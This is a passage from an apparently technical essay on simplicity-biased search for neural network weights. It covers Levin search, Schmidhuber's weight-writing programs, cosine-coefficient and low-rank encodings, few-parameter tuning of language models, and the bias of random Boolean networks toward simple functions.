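K is small for the all-ones set because a program of four small numbers in Piepenbrock and Brugman's 13-instruction language writes all 100 weights. If each number takes four bits, the program is 16 bits long and has a prior probability of 1 in 65,536. A uniform search of 65,536 draws has only about a 1 in 12,000 chance of finding any fit, and a smaller chance of finding the rule.

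| Parameter set to find | Draws, uniform prior | Draws, universal prior |
|---|---|---|
| Any that fits the three examples | about 2^30 | at most 2^16 |
| All weights equal to 1 | 2^800 | at most 2^16 |
| One particular patternless set | 2^800 | about 2^800 or more |

The 16-bit figure and the constant factor both depend on the language, but 16 is so far below 800 that using another ordinary language would not change the conclusion. The program in cybertronai's version counts the ones directly instead of writing weights, and takes 15 bits in a language with eight instructions. These figures leave out running time. Some randomly drawn programs never stop, so a practical search needs a time limit.

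The universal prior does not guarantee that the first parameter set to fit the examples implements the right rule. Repeating a weight of 25 followed by 24 zeros four times also fits the three examples, but the unit then adds up only four of its inputs and multiplies the sum by 25. This wrong parameter set is simple, but it needs a longer program than the all-ones set because the program has to contain the number 25 and a second loop. If that takes 20 more bits, the universal prior gives it about a millionth of the all-ones set's probability. Putting the ones in the example inputs at random positions would usually rule it out.

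The last row of the table shows the drawback of the bias. A program that prints a patternless set must contain all 800 bits and mark where they end. A simple code for the length adds 19 bits, so the universal prior may need half a million times as many draws as the uniform one, apart from the constant. *Algorithmic Probability-guided Supervised Machine Learning on Non-differentiable Spaces* (2019) similarly concludes that a search ordered by algorithmic complexity is faster when the best parameters are simple, but may be slower than random search on another large class of problems.

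No prior avoids this trade-off. *The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) proves that if uniform sampling succeeds with probability p per draw, any given algorithm can succeed with probability q or more on at most a fraction p/q of all search problems with targets of that size. When the target is a single parameter set, this follows because probabilities add up to 1. For example, a prior can give a probability of at least one in a million to at most a million of the unit's 2^800 parameter sets. A learner has to choose which sets get that much probability, and the universal prior favors those with short programs.

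Franz (2015), in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, uses the counting bound to recommend how to search. Since most strings have no short program, a method that looks for short programs can ignore nearly all strings and concentrate on the small compressible fraction. The 100-weight unit has 2^800 parameter sets, but there are only 131,071 programs of at most 16 bits. Franz adds that the number of programs doubles with every bit of length, so listing them soon becomes impractical for harder problems.

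### Counting parameters is not counting functions

The unit is the worst case for uniform search because each of its 2^800 parameter sets computes a different function. When the input contains a single 1, the output reveals the corresponding weight, so changing any weight changes the function. Only one parameter set therefore counts correctly.

A small change to the formula breaks this link. If the parameter set has one extra bit, and the unit ignores its weights and adds up its inputs whenever that bit is 1, then half of the 2^801 parameter sets count the ones correctly. Uniform search finds one in two draws on average. Almost every parameter set that fits the three examples is correct, because fits with the extra bit at 0 are about a billion times rarer than fits with it at 1. Nearly all of the correct parameter sets have patternless weights, which play the same role as the padding in Buzaglo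 and colleagues' example.

The example shows that the proof cannot rule out this behavior, but not that ordinary networks behave this way, because someone who knew the answer designed that extra bit. When many of a model's parameter sets can produce the same function, we have to measure how often random weights produce simple functions. In small networks with Boolean inputs, they often do.

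## Levin search: trying short programs that write the weights

Drawing short programs finds the 100 weights that count ones in far fewer draws than uniform search, but the number of draws doesn't measure how long the programs run. A search that lets each program finish may get stuck on one that never stops. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a search that avoids this by giving every program a time limit, which is longer for shorter programs.

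### How Levin search divides its time

Levin search needs a programming language and a quick way to check a proposed solution. When the programs write a model's weights, the check is to load the weights and see whether the model gives the right answers on the training examples. Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, set out the procedure in phases:

1. In phase i, take every program of at most i bits.
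2. Run each program of L bits for at most 2^(i−L) steps.
3. If a program's output passes the check, stop and return it.
4. Otherwise start phase i + 1, which gives every program twice as much time.

The table shows the number of steps that one program gets.

| Program length | Phase 5 | Phase 10 | Phase 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 8 | 256 | 8,192 |
| 5 bits | 1 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 10 bits | none | 1 | 32 |
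| 15 bits | none | none | 1 |

A program that loops forever uses up its share of each phase but cannot block other programs. Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues show in *Frontier Search* that a search ranking programs by length alone never gets past the first program that doesn't halt. Levin search repeats work because every phase restarts the programs from the beginning. But each phase is twice as long as the one before, so the repeats at most double the total running time.

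### The time bound and Levin complexity

Suppose that a program of L bits produces a solution, and that running and checking it takes t steps. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives Solomonoff's derivation of how long the search can take to reach it. With a small correction, it goes like this:

1. No program is the beginning of another, so the weights 2^-L of all programs add up to at most 1. Phase i therefore takes at most 2^i steps.
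2. Phases 1 to i together take at most 2 + 4 + … + 2^i steps, which is less than 2^(i+1).
3. The program finishes in the first phase whose limit 2^(i−L) is at least t. The limit was below t one phase earlier, so it is now below 2t, and 2^i is below 2^(L+1)·t.
4. The whole search therefore takes fewer than 2^(L+2)·t steps.

Chedid gives 2^(L+1) instead, because that version assumes the last time limit exactly equals the runtime. In both versions, the search takes about 2^L times as long as running the right program would if it were already known.

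The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so the one with the smallest 2^L·t sets the limit. Taking the logarithm of this product gives Levin complexity, written Kt:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of L + log2 t among programs that print x.

One bit of length counts as much as a doubling of the runtime, so a program that is ten bits shorter than another can run 1,024 times as long and get the same score. Unlike K, Kt is computable. Once we have one program that prints x, only finitely many programs could beat its score, and each would have to finish within a limited time, so we can try them all.

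Sun and colleagues point out that this balance between program length and speed doesn't suit every purpose. Someone who wants a tight upper bound on K should care more about length, while someone who will run the program every day should care more about speed.

Textbooks often describe Levin search as optimal, meaning that it is slower than the best program by only a constant factor. This applies when one program solves larger and larger instances of a problem, so that t grows with the size of the instance while 2^L stays the same. The guarantee is of little use to a learner with a single training set, because for a single instance the constant factor accounts for most of the search time. The bound also applies only to the time needed to find a program that passes the check. Whether that program is right on new cases depends on whether the rule behind the data is simple in the chosen language.

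### Schmidhuber's weight-writing machine

*Discovering Solutions with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (Schmidhuber, 1995) applied the idea to neural networks. The journal version appeared in 1997 as *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability*. The programs write the weights of a linear unit with 100 inputs rather than making predictions themselves, so the search favours simple parameter sets.

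Schmidhuber's version was probabilistic. It drew programs at random instead of working through them in order, and it also chose the maximum runtime at random, as he explains in a later paper, *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*. A simple scheme shows why this works. Each draw picks a program of L bits with probability 2^-L and a time limit of 2^j steps with probability 2^-j. A program that needs t steps then gets enough time with a probability between 1/t and 2/t. If that program solves the problem, a single draw succeeds with a probability of at least 2^-L/t, which is 2^-Kt for the best program. The scheme is Guess and Check with a prior based on Levin complexity.

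Piepenbrock and Brugman list the machine's 13 instructions. A program is a row of whole numbers, in which each instruction's number comes first and its arguments follow. The solutions need only four of the instructions:

| Number | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OUTPUT a | writes the contents of address a as the next weight |
| 2 | JUMP a | continues at address a |
| 7 | ALLOCATE n | adds n cells of working memory |
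| 8 | INCREMENT a | adds 1 to the contents of address a |

The other nine instructions stop the program, jump if a condition holds, add, subtract, multiply, copy, decrease a cell by 1, read an input and free memory. The program occupies addresses 0, 1, 2 and so on, and working memory has negative addresses, so a program can read its own code as data.

Schmidhuber set two tasks, each with 100 binary inputs and three training examples. In the counting task, the unit has to output the number of ones in the input, so every weight must be 1. In the position task, it has to output the sum of the positions that contain a one, so an input with ones in positions 3 and 10 should give 13. The only weights that do this for every input are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100.

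### A complete run on the counting task

Piepenbrock and Brugman repeated both experiments in 2020 and found the same solutions as Schmidhuber. Their search for the counting weights goes through four lengths, measured in numbers rather than bits:

- **Length 1.** The only program is STOP. It writes no weights and fails the check.
- **Length 2.** There are six programs. One of them, [1, 0], writes a single weight and runs off its end, so the search keeps it as a possible beginning for longer programs. Another, [2, 0], jumps to itself until the search cuts it off after 512 steps.
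- **Length 3.** STOP is the only instruction that fits in one more place, so the new programs are unfinished ones with STOP added. The search also runs [2, 0] again, for 1,024 steps this time.
- **Length 4.** Two programs match all three examples, [1, 0, 2, 0] and [1, 1, 2, 0].

In [1, 0, 2, 0], the first two numbers mean "output the contents of address 0". Address 0 holds the program's own first number, which is 1, so the machine writes a weight of 1. The last two numbers mean "jump to address 0", which restarts the program. Each weight takes two steps, so after 200 steps all 100 weights are 1. Step 201 would write a weight that doesn't exist, so the machine halts with an error. The search then loads the weights into the unit, which counts correctly on every input.

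This program works only because OUTPUT is instruction number 1. The other solution, [1, 1, 2, 0], reads its 1 from address 1, where it is an argument, so an equivalent program would still exist if OUTPUT had a different number. Small changes elsewhere break the program. For example, [1, 0, 2, 2] writes one weight and then repeats the same jump until its time runs out.

The experiment's summary lists 74 program runs and 17,384 steps up to this length, but the printed log has more entries. At four bits per number, the program is 16 bits long, and it runs for 201 steps. The running time adds only log₂ 201 ≈ 7.7 bits, so the Kt of the 100 weights is at most about 24 bits.

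### The position task

For the position task, Piepenbrock and Brugman's search found the program [7, 1, 8, −1, 1, −1, 2, 2]. It sets up one memory cell, adds 1 to it, writes its contents as a weight and jumps back to the addition. The weights come out as 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the run takes 303 steps. The search reached this program after trying 16,733 others. Of the 34,341 programs it ran up to length eight, no other matched the three examples.

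This is a better test of the method than counting, because all 100 weights are different. A learner that prefers small or repeated weights would not choose them. Gradient descent can't find them either if it starts with every weight at zero, because inputs that are on in exactly the same examples always keep equal weights. Three examples divide the inputs into at most 2^3 = 8 such groups, so the trained unit has at most eight different weights, while the rule needs 100. A short program can produce the whole series because each weight follows simply from the one before.

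The 2020 experiments differ from the original in several ways. Piepenbrock and Brugman went through the programs in a fixed order instead of sampling them, but Schmidhuber had reported very similar results with both methods. They started each new program with 512 steps, whereas Levin's rule starts with one. They also measured program length in numbers rather than bits, so a program that is one number longer gets half as much time. One number takes three or four bits, so Levin's rule would cut the time to about a tenth.

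They also limited working memory to 10 cells, where Schmidhuber allowed 1,000, and this changed the answer slightly. Schmidhuber's program for the position task ends in [2, 0] instead of [2, 2], so it jumps all the way back and sets up a new cell for every weight. It needs 100 cells, so the smaller limit rules it out.

### A direct search for a counting program

cybertronai's reimplementation leaves out the weights. Its programs read the 100 input bits and output the count themselves, so the search looks for a simple function rather than a simple parameter set. For this task the difference is small, because only one set of weights computes the count. In a model where many parameter sets compute the same function, a short program for the function would not single out any of them.

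The language has eight instructions of three bits each. Most of them put numbers on a stack (a pile from which the program can take only the top items) or combine them. The solution has five instructions:

1. Put 0 on the stack.
2. Mark this place as the start of a loop.
3. Read the next input bit.
4. Add it to the running total.
5. Go back to the mark if any input is left.

This 15-bit program first runs in round 15, with a limit of one step. cybertronai gives its runtime as 402 steps, so the search cuts it off nine times, the last in round 23, when the limit is 2^8 = 256 steps. In round 24 the limit is 2^9 = 512, and the program finishes and matches the three examples. It then gives the correct count for all 200 new inputs.

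The search ran 770,603 program trials in about a second on a laptop. More than half were repeats, because there are only 299,592 different programs of up to six instructions, the maximum that cybertronai allowed. The trials took 5.8 million steps in all, or between seven and eight each, because most programs crash or finish almost immediately. The time limits were far higher. Each instruction takes three bits, so one program can be the beginning of another, and step 1 of the derivation fails. As a result, each of the six program lengths can take up to 2^24 steps in the last round, or about 100 million in total.

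cybertronai varied the random seed five times and found the same program each time. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, since the seed changes only the example inputs and the search always tries programs in the same order.

### What the search costs

Levin search is practical for these tasks because the answers are very short. Schaul and Schmidhuber write that the fastest program for a real problem is unlikely to be shorter than 50 bits, which is 12 or 13 numbers on Schmidhuber's machine. Finding a 50-bit program that runs for 200 steps takes about 2^50 × 200 steps. That is about seven years on a computer that executes a billion steps per second, and up to four times that in the worst case. A program ten bits longer with the same runtime would take more than 7,000 years.

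Learning from real data probably takes much longer programs. The classifiers that Goldblum and colleagues compressed came with about 2.5 KB of code, or 20,000 bits, not counting the weights. That is only an upper bound on the shortest program, but Levin search would be feasible only if the shortest program were about 400 times shorter, or roughly 50 bits. The 1997 abstract limits its claim to "certain toy problems" and leaves large applications for later.

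Marcus Hutter found a way to reduce the factor 2^L to about five. His algorithm starts with a correct but slow program and looks for proofs that some faster program always gives the same output. According to Chedid, however, the proof search adds time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. This added time does not depend on the size of the problem, which is an advantage for very large instances, but for a single training set it may be just as prohibitive as the factor 2^L.

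The choice of instructions also greatly affects how many programs the search must try, as the general objection about description languages would suggest. When Piepenbrock and Brugman replaced OUTPUT with an instruction that must also name the weight it writes to, the solution to the position task grew from eight numbers to nine, and the search found it after 69,349 programs instead of 16,733. cybertronai's *levin-add-positions* solves the same task after only 58 programs. Its six instructions include one that loads the current position and one that multiplies by the current input bit, and the language automatically runs every program once for each input. A solution therefore needs three instructions: load the position, multiply it by the bit and add the result to the total.

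That search is hardly a test of Levin's method. The programs contain no loops, so all programs of the same length take equally long and the time limits make no difference. More importantly, the choice of the six instructions already made the solution much easier to find. The same is true to a lesser degree of the counting language, which has a built-in instruction for looping until the input ends. I would give more weight to the results from the 13-instruction machine because it is more general, though both of its tasks can still be solved with a loop of two or three instructions.

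Schaul and Schmidhuber treat the trade-off between a general language and a fast search as unavoidable. They tested an extremely biased language on 100 logic problems with 250 variables each. Half of the problems had no solution. One existing solver was fast on problems with a solution but never stopped on the others, while a second was slower but handled both. Their language could express only "run the slow solver" and "run the fast solver with random seed number k". The combined search took at most about three times as long as the better solver on each kind of problem. The method is useful in practice, but almost all of its knowledge is in the two solvers.

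### Reusing earlier solutions

Another way to shorten the program is to let it refer to programs the search has already found, which Chedid says Solomonoff proposed in 1985. If a new task needs a 40-bit routine that is already stored under a 10-bit name, the solution is 30 bits shorter and the search is about a billion times faster.

Schmidhuber and colleagues first tried a simpler approach, raising the probability of each program that had worked so that later searches would favour it. But Schmidhuber notes that such adjustments can overfit, so a change that helped with one problem may slow down the search on the next. The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) instead freezes each successful program in memory, where later programs can run it or copy and edit it. On each new task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent solution and half on fresh ones, so an unhelpful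 solution wastes at most about half of the search.

New programs in OOPS can also change the probabilities of their own later instructions, so a program can begin with a few instructions that make the rest easier to find. Schmidhuber shows that the search time still stays within a small factor, such as eight, of t/P, where P is the probability of a solution under the initial bias and t is its runtime. For plain Levin search, the factor is four, from step 4 of the derivation above.

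In the main experiment, OOPS solved 60 tasks in a row. The first 30 required it to write k ones followed by k twos, for k from 1 to 30, and it found a general program for this in about 0.3 days on an ordinary PC. The other 30 were Towers of Hanoi puzzles, in which the player moves a stack of k disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Within a few more days, OOPS found a program that solved every case up to 30 disks.

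The shortest solution for 30 disks has 2^30 − 1 moves, more than a billion, so no search through sequences of moves would find it. But a short recursive program can generate them all by moving the top k − 1 disks out of the way, moving the largest disk, and putting the k − 1 disks back on top of it. A program that writes k ones followed by k twos can have a similar structure. It writes a 1, calls itself for k − 1, and writes a 2. Schmidhuber reports that reusing the earlier solution made the search about 1,000 times faster, which is equivalent to shortening the program by about ten bits.

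Ten bits is a real gain, but it came from a sequence of tasks that Schmidhuber had arranged so that the easier one would help with the harder one. He also supplied instructions for defining recursive functions and for the puzzle itself. Earlier solutions help only if later tasks resemble them, as the counting argument for series of problems shows, and expecting that resemblance is an assumption about the world.

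### Guiding the search with a policy

The factor 2^L in the time bound is 1/P, where P is the probability that the search gives to the right program. These probabilities can come from program length or from a model trained on earlier problems. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) applies this idea to problems in which a single agent must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Its LevinTS algorithm replaces the preference for short programs with a policy, which gives a probability to every sequence of actions. The paper proves a bound on the number of search steps in terms of the probability the policy gives to sequences that reach the goal.

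A policy can greatly raise or lower a solution's probability. Suppose the only solution is 20 actions long, with four options at each step. If all options are equally likely, the solution's probability is one in 4^20, or about one in a trillion. A policy that gives each correct action a probability of 80% raises this to about 1 in 87. But a policy that has learned to favor the wrong actions, and gives each correct one only 10%, lowers it to one in 10^20, which is far worse than using no policy.

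## Describing many weights by a few numbers and searching those

Changing one number in a program can change every weight it writes, so finding a nearly correct program in Levin search doesn't help locate a better one. In 2010 Schmidhuber and two colleagues replaced the programs with a fixed formula that turns a few numbers into many weights. A small change to one of these numbers changes the weights only slightly, so a search can improve a good candidate step by step. The drawback is that the formula favours one kind of pattern.

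### From coefficients to weights

In *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber borrowed a method from image compression. An image can be written as a sum of cosine waves, and leaving out the finest waves does little harm because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. The numbers that set the strength of each wave are called coefficients. A few of them produce a whole network in three steps:

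1. Write the coefficients into a grid of the same size as the weight matrix. Start in the top-left corner, where the slowest waves belong, and continue along the diagonals. Fill the rest with zeros.
2. Apply the inverse cosine transform, which adds up the waves.
3. Cut the resulting matrix into the weights from the inputs, the weights between units and the thresholds.

For a single row of N weights, Koutník, Schmidhuber and Gomez (2012), in *A Frequency-Domain Encoding for Neuroevolution*, give the transform as

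w_k = (1/√N) · (c_0 + 2 Σ_n c_n cos[πn(k + ½)/N]),

where k runs from 0 to N − 1 and n from 1 to N − 1. For a matrix, the same formula applies first to every column and then to every row.

Take a 4 × 4 matrix. A coefficient in the top-left corner alone makes all 16 weights equal. If that corner is zero and the positions just below it and just to its right each hold a 2, the weights are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
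|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1.85 | 1.31 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Row 2 | 1.31 | 0.77 | 0.00 | −0.54 |
| Row 3 | 0.54 | 0.00 | −0.77 | −1.31 |
| Row 4 | 0.00 | −0.54 | −1.31 | −1.85 |

Two numbers produced a smooth slope of 16 weights. In a 100 × 100 matrix, the same two numbers produce that slope across 10,000 weights, but each weight is 25 times smaller.

### Results on small control tasks

The 2010 search goes through bit strings, starting with short ones, and tries every way of dividing each string's bits among different numbers of units and coefficients. A one-bit coefficient can be −20 or 20, and a two-bit one can be −20, −6.7, 6.7 or 20. Decoding always finishes, so the search doesn't need Levin's time limits.

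In the pole tasks, the network pushes a cart left and right to keep one or two hinged poles upright for 100,000 time steps. In the maze, it receives a signal at the start of a corridor and has to remember it until the junction at the far end. In the last task, it swings an arm and releases a ball.

| Task | Weights | Coefficients | Bits for coefficients | Networks tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pole | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
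| One pole, speeds hidden | 4 | 3 | 6 | 290 |
| Two poles | 8 | 6 | 16 | 773,070 |
| Two poles, speeds hidden | 5 | 5 | 17 | 1,229,012 |
| Maze | 77 | 10 | 10 | 85,838 |
| Ball throwing | 10 | 9 | 9 | 5,804 |

The search tried only eight networks in the first task. It began with the six that have a single coefficient of one or two bits, which all failed because each network's weights were equal. It then moved to the four networks with two one-bit coefficients, and the second of these balanced the pole. The fourth task uses as many coefficients as weights, so the saving comes entirely from storing each coefficient in three or four bits.

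The maze results give some evidence that a short description helps a network handle new cases. The 77-weight network can be described in 19 bits, including its size, and it solves corridors of length 5, 50 and 1,000. The search also found a 32-weight network, but it takes 21 bits to describe and works only at length 5. The larger network is therefore simpler when measured by description length, but two networks are too few to establish a rule.

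Koutník and colleagues also ran Guess and Check on the one-pole task, drawing either the six weights directly or coefficients of the cosine formula. With direct draws, 24% of 100-draw runs found a solution, a success rate of about one draw in 365. With two or three coefficients, more than 90% of runs succeeded, a rate of at least one draw in 44. With five or six coefficients, the runs did worse than direct draws. The gain on this task therefore comes from leaving out the fast waves, not from the cosine formula by itself.

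### An octopus arm and a racing car

Larger networks need too many coefficients for a search to try every bit string. The 2012 experiments instead used an evolution strategy. It draws candidates from a bell curve over the coefficients, tests them, and shifts the curve towards those that score well. A controller with 3,680 weights had to make a simulated octopus arm with ten compartments touch a target. With 20 coefficients, the search reached a score of 0.75 after 455 evaluations on average, more than 11 times faster than evolving every weight separately.

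The result depended on how the weights were arranged. The successful version used a four-dimensional grid that placed weights for neighbouring compartments and related muscles next to each other. This arrangement built in knowledge about the arm that the search would otherwise have had to find. With all the weights in one flat matrix, searches with 80 coefficients or fewer did not reach the same average score within 6,000 evaluations.

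The controllers with 20 coefficients also did best from two new starting positions of the arm, and nearly as well as from the three used during evolution. The same coefficients can be decoded into a network of another size, so Koutník and colleagues could test the controllers on arms with 3 to 20 compartments without further training. Controllers with 20 and 40 coefficients generalized best in these tests too.

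In *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Koutnik, Cuccu and colleagues (2013) extended the method to video. They evolved recurrent networks with more than a million weights that drove a simulated car around a track using images from the driver's seat. They considered it infeasible to evolve even tens of thousands of weights one by one.

### Patterns that become expensive

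With a fixed number of coefficients, the search treats all parameter sets the formula can produce equally and gives all others zero probability. This is a much cruder Occam prior than Solomonoff's, which gives every parameter set some probability.

In Schmidhuber's counting task for the linear unit with 100 weights, a single coefficient, equal to 10, produces all the weights. In his position task, the weights lie on a straight line, which is not a cosine wave, so reproducing them exactly takes 51 coefficients. Schmidhuber's program uses eight numbers. Two coefficients approximate every weight to within 9, which may be good enough for steering an arm but not for exact arithmetic.

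Sparse patterns are even harder to describe with a few coefficients. A 4 × 4 matrix with a single 1 and fifteen zeros needs all 16, wherever the 1 is, whereas a program only has to specify the 1's position. Koutník and colleagues note that a sum of waves also needs many terms when a matrix is smooth in one region and changes quickly in another. They suggest wavelets, which are short local waves, as a possible remedy.

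The order of the units also matters, because swapping two hidden units can turn a smooth weight matrix into a jagged one without changing the function. One function can therefore have a parameter set that this encoding describes with few numbers and a great many others that need more. The 2010 paper acknowledges that its tasks might look hard under a different ordering of the weights. Inputs such as image pixels have a natural order, which is one reason to expect the method to suit vision.

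### Comparison with a smaller network

Evolving 20 coefficients is easier than evolving 3,680 weights, but so is evolving a small ordinary network. *Training and Generating Neural Networks in Compressed Weight Space* (Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) compares networks described by coefficients with small ordinary networks on text prediction, using gradient descent to train the coefficients. The score is in bits per character, and lower is better.

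| Network | Trained numbers | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Large, ordinary weights | 47.0 million | 1.29 |
| Large, weights from coefficients | 4.8 million | 1.44 |
| Small, ordinary weights | 4.8 million | 1.47 |

The encoding gained little over using a smaller network. Smooth weight matrices seem to have no great advantage in this task, where neighbouring units have no natural relation to each other.

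A different encoding did better in the same kind of comparison. *Low Rank Factorizations are Indirect Encodings for Deep Neuroevolution* (Garbus and Pollack, 2025) writes each weight matrix as the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one, and evolves only these two factors. The paper applies this to a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, with about 100,000 weights. The factors contained about 76,000 numbers, so the search space was only slightly smaller. An ordinary transformer with only 11,671 weights took hundreds of generations to reach the level at which the factored one began. The advantage therefore came mostly from the structure of the weights, not the size of the search space. The results still fell short of networks trained by gradient descent.

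Factoring also removes two of the problems with cosines. Reordering the rows or columns doesn't change how narrow the factors can be, and a matrix with a single nonzero weight needs factors only one number wide. But a 100 × 100 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere needs factors as wide as the matrix itself, even though a very short program can write it. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (2025) reports that such encodings also fail to carry skills from one task to another, though they avoid getting stuck in poor solutions more easily than direct encodings.

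### Ordering parameters by estimated complexity

Another approach keeps every parameter set available and changes only the search order. In *Algorithmic Probability-Guided Machine Learning on Non-Differentiable Spaces*, Hernández-Orozco, Zenil and colleagues (2021) estimate each candidate's algorithmic entropy from small blocks, much as Bakhtiarifard and colleagues did for trained weights, and try the simplest candidates first.

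Their first example is a formula with two 8-bit parameters, whose correct values are 10101011 and 01010101 in binary. This pair has an estimated complexity of 44.3 bits, compared with 47.7 for the average pair. From the 3.4-bit difference, they expect the search to find the pair at least 2^3.4, or about 11, times sooner. The pair is number 1,026 in a list of 65,281, which they describe as nearly 65 times faster. That figure compares the search with going through the whole list, but a random search that never repeats a candidate goes through only half the list on average, and the gain over such a search is about 32 times. In a second example, the parameters of a pair of differential equations were number 5,093 out of 65,536, about six times faster than the same kind of random search.

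Both answers have visible patterns, and the first consists almost entirely of alternating digits. The method may be slower on what Hernández-Orozco and colleagues call "another large class of problems", because half of all candidates are in the second half of the list, and a random order reaches each of those sooner on average. They also point out that ordinary calculus solves the first example directly.

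The order takes a lot of computation to produce, but a finished table can be reused. The table they cite covers strings of up to 16 bits, and each further bit doubles its size. For larger models, they optimise one block of bits at a time. This method was 98.1% accurate at sorting new images made by eleven simple rules. But they had chosen the rules and starting patterns at random, so they expected no significant speed-up from the ordering. The result is therefore better evidence for their complexity-based measure of error than for their search order.

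### Searching small changes to language models

The most successful recent work describes a change to existing weights with a few numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, adjust a trained language model by replacing each weight matrix W with

W′ = W + UΣ(v_1P_1 + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the strongest patterns already present in W, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers v_1 to v_u, which all the weight matrices can share. With 13 such numbers, a model with 7.6 billion weights improved from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a second set of experiments, the model scored 88.2% before training and 91.8% after training the 13 numbers, so the measured gain depends heavily on how the model is tested before training.

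At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take 208 bits. The new parameter set is simple only to someone who already has the old model, because a full description has to include the old weights. Ebtekar and colleagues describe this kind of information vantage point. The error guarantee that Goldblum and colleagues use still applies if the old model and the random matrices were fixed before anyone saw the training problems. For 208 bits and 7,500 problems, it limits the extra error on new problems to about 10 percentage points with 99% confidence. The requirement that the old model was fixed beforehand may not hold because, as Morris and colleagues note, the model may have seen similar problems in its original training.

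They still used gradients to find the numbers. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, showed that a search without gradients can do as well when there are very few numbers to find. Their method tests one setting of the numbers on 256 problems, fits a statistical model that predicts the success rate of untried settings, and uses the predictions to choose the next setting. They compared this method with GRPO, a standard training method that uses gradients to make correct answers more likely, on ten models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights.

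With up to four numbers, the search matched or beat GRPO on average, using about 30% as much computation. The Qwen2.5 models gained the most. For one of them, searching four numbers raised the score on a set of harder mathematics problems by 10.3 points, compared with 6.9 for GRPO. Three other base models improved by at most 1.9 points under GRPO with so few numbers, so there was little improvement for either method to find.

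The advantage fades as dimensions are added. On two Qwen2.5 models, the search was 1.6 points behind GRPO with 64 dimensions, within the margin of error, and 4.7 points behind with 256. Larger gains require more dimensions. On the model that gained 10.3 points with four dimensions, GRPO gained 16.9 with 256 and 28.5 with 81 million.

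## Random weights in Boolean networks: simple functions are common

The searches described so far were all for simple parameter sets, but weights with no pattern can also compute a simple function. Sampling experiments on small networks show that this happens much more often than it would if every function were equally likely.

### Drawing 2,001 weights at random

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network small enough for the same function to turn up repeatedly. It takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. It has two hidden layers of 40 rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. The network has 2,001 parameters, including the thresholds.

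Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so each function is a list of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that the network can compute almost all of them. They sampled up to 10 billion random parameter sets, without any training, and counted how often each function appeared.

If every function were equally likely, 10 billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The actual frequencies followed Zipf's law, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. The function of rank r had a probability of about

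P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r).

The formula has no adjustable constants. It gives the most common function a probability of 1 in 89, about 4 × 10^36 times its probability of 2^-128 under uniform sampling over functions. The millionth most common function is still about 4 × 10^30 times as likely as under uniform sampling.

Sampling can check this curve only down to probabilities of about one in 10 billion. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities of all the functions span 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range comes from extending the curve past this limit. The samples alone show that the most common functions are far more probable than 2^-128, the probability each function would have if all were equally likely. A function that appears 100 times in 10 billion draws has a probability of about 10^-8, which is about 3 × 10^30 times as large.

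The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated complexity with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which splits the list of 128 outputs into segments that have not appeared earlier in the list. A repetitive list has few segments and gets a low score. Every function with a high probability had a low score. The score depends on the arbitrary order in which the inputs are listed, but probability was also related to the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, which does not depend on that order.

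Uniform draws within fixed limits and Gaussian draws of several widths gave almost the same curve. Valle Pérez and colleagues also expect the number of parameters to matter little once the network is large enough to compute all the functions. In the linear unit with 100 weights, by contrast, each additional 8-bit weight made the right answer 256 times rarer.

They also looked for the effect in a larger network with four convolutional layers, which are standard for images. They drew 250 sets of weights and recorded how each network labelled the same 1,000 photographs. No labelling would repeat in so small a sample, so they estimated each one's probability with a formula that is exact for infinitely wide networks. Labellings with fewer boundaries near the images were more probable. This agrees with the Boolean result, although the probabilities there were counted from samples.

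### Why a common function has a short description

There is a general reason to expect common functions to be simple. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derive it for any computable rule that turns inputs into outputs. For a network with parameter sets of N bits, the derivation has four steps:

1. Write a program that goes through all 2^N parameter sets, works out which function each one computes, and lists every function f with its share P(f) of the total. This program needs only the network's formula and the number N.
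2. Give each function a code word, using short ones for functions with large shares. A standard method, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, needs about log2(1/P(f)) + 1 bits.
3. The program and the code word together identify f. Therefore K(f) ≤ log2(1/P(f)) + c, where c covers the network's formula, N and some fixed instructions.
4. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f)+c).

In the model f(x) = w2·w1·x with two four-bit weights, 31 of the 256 weight settings produce the function that always returns 0, which gets a five-bit code word. Only one setting produces 64x, which gets a nine-bit code word.

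Since K is uncomputable, Dingle and colleagues replace it with an estimate such as the Lempel-Ziv score and allow for a change of scale:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b).

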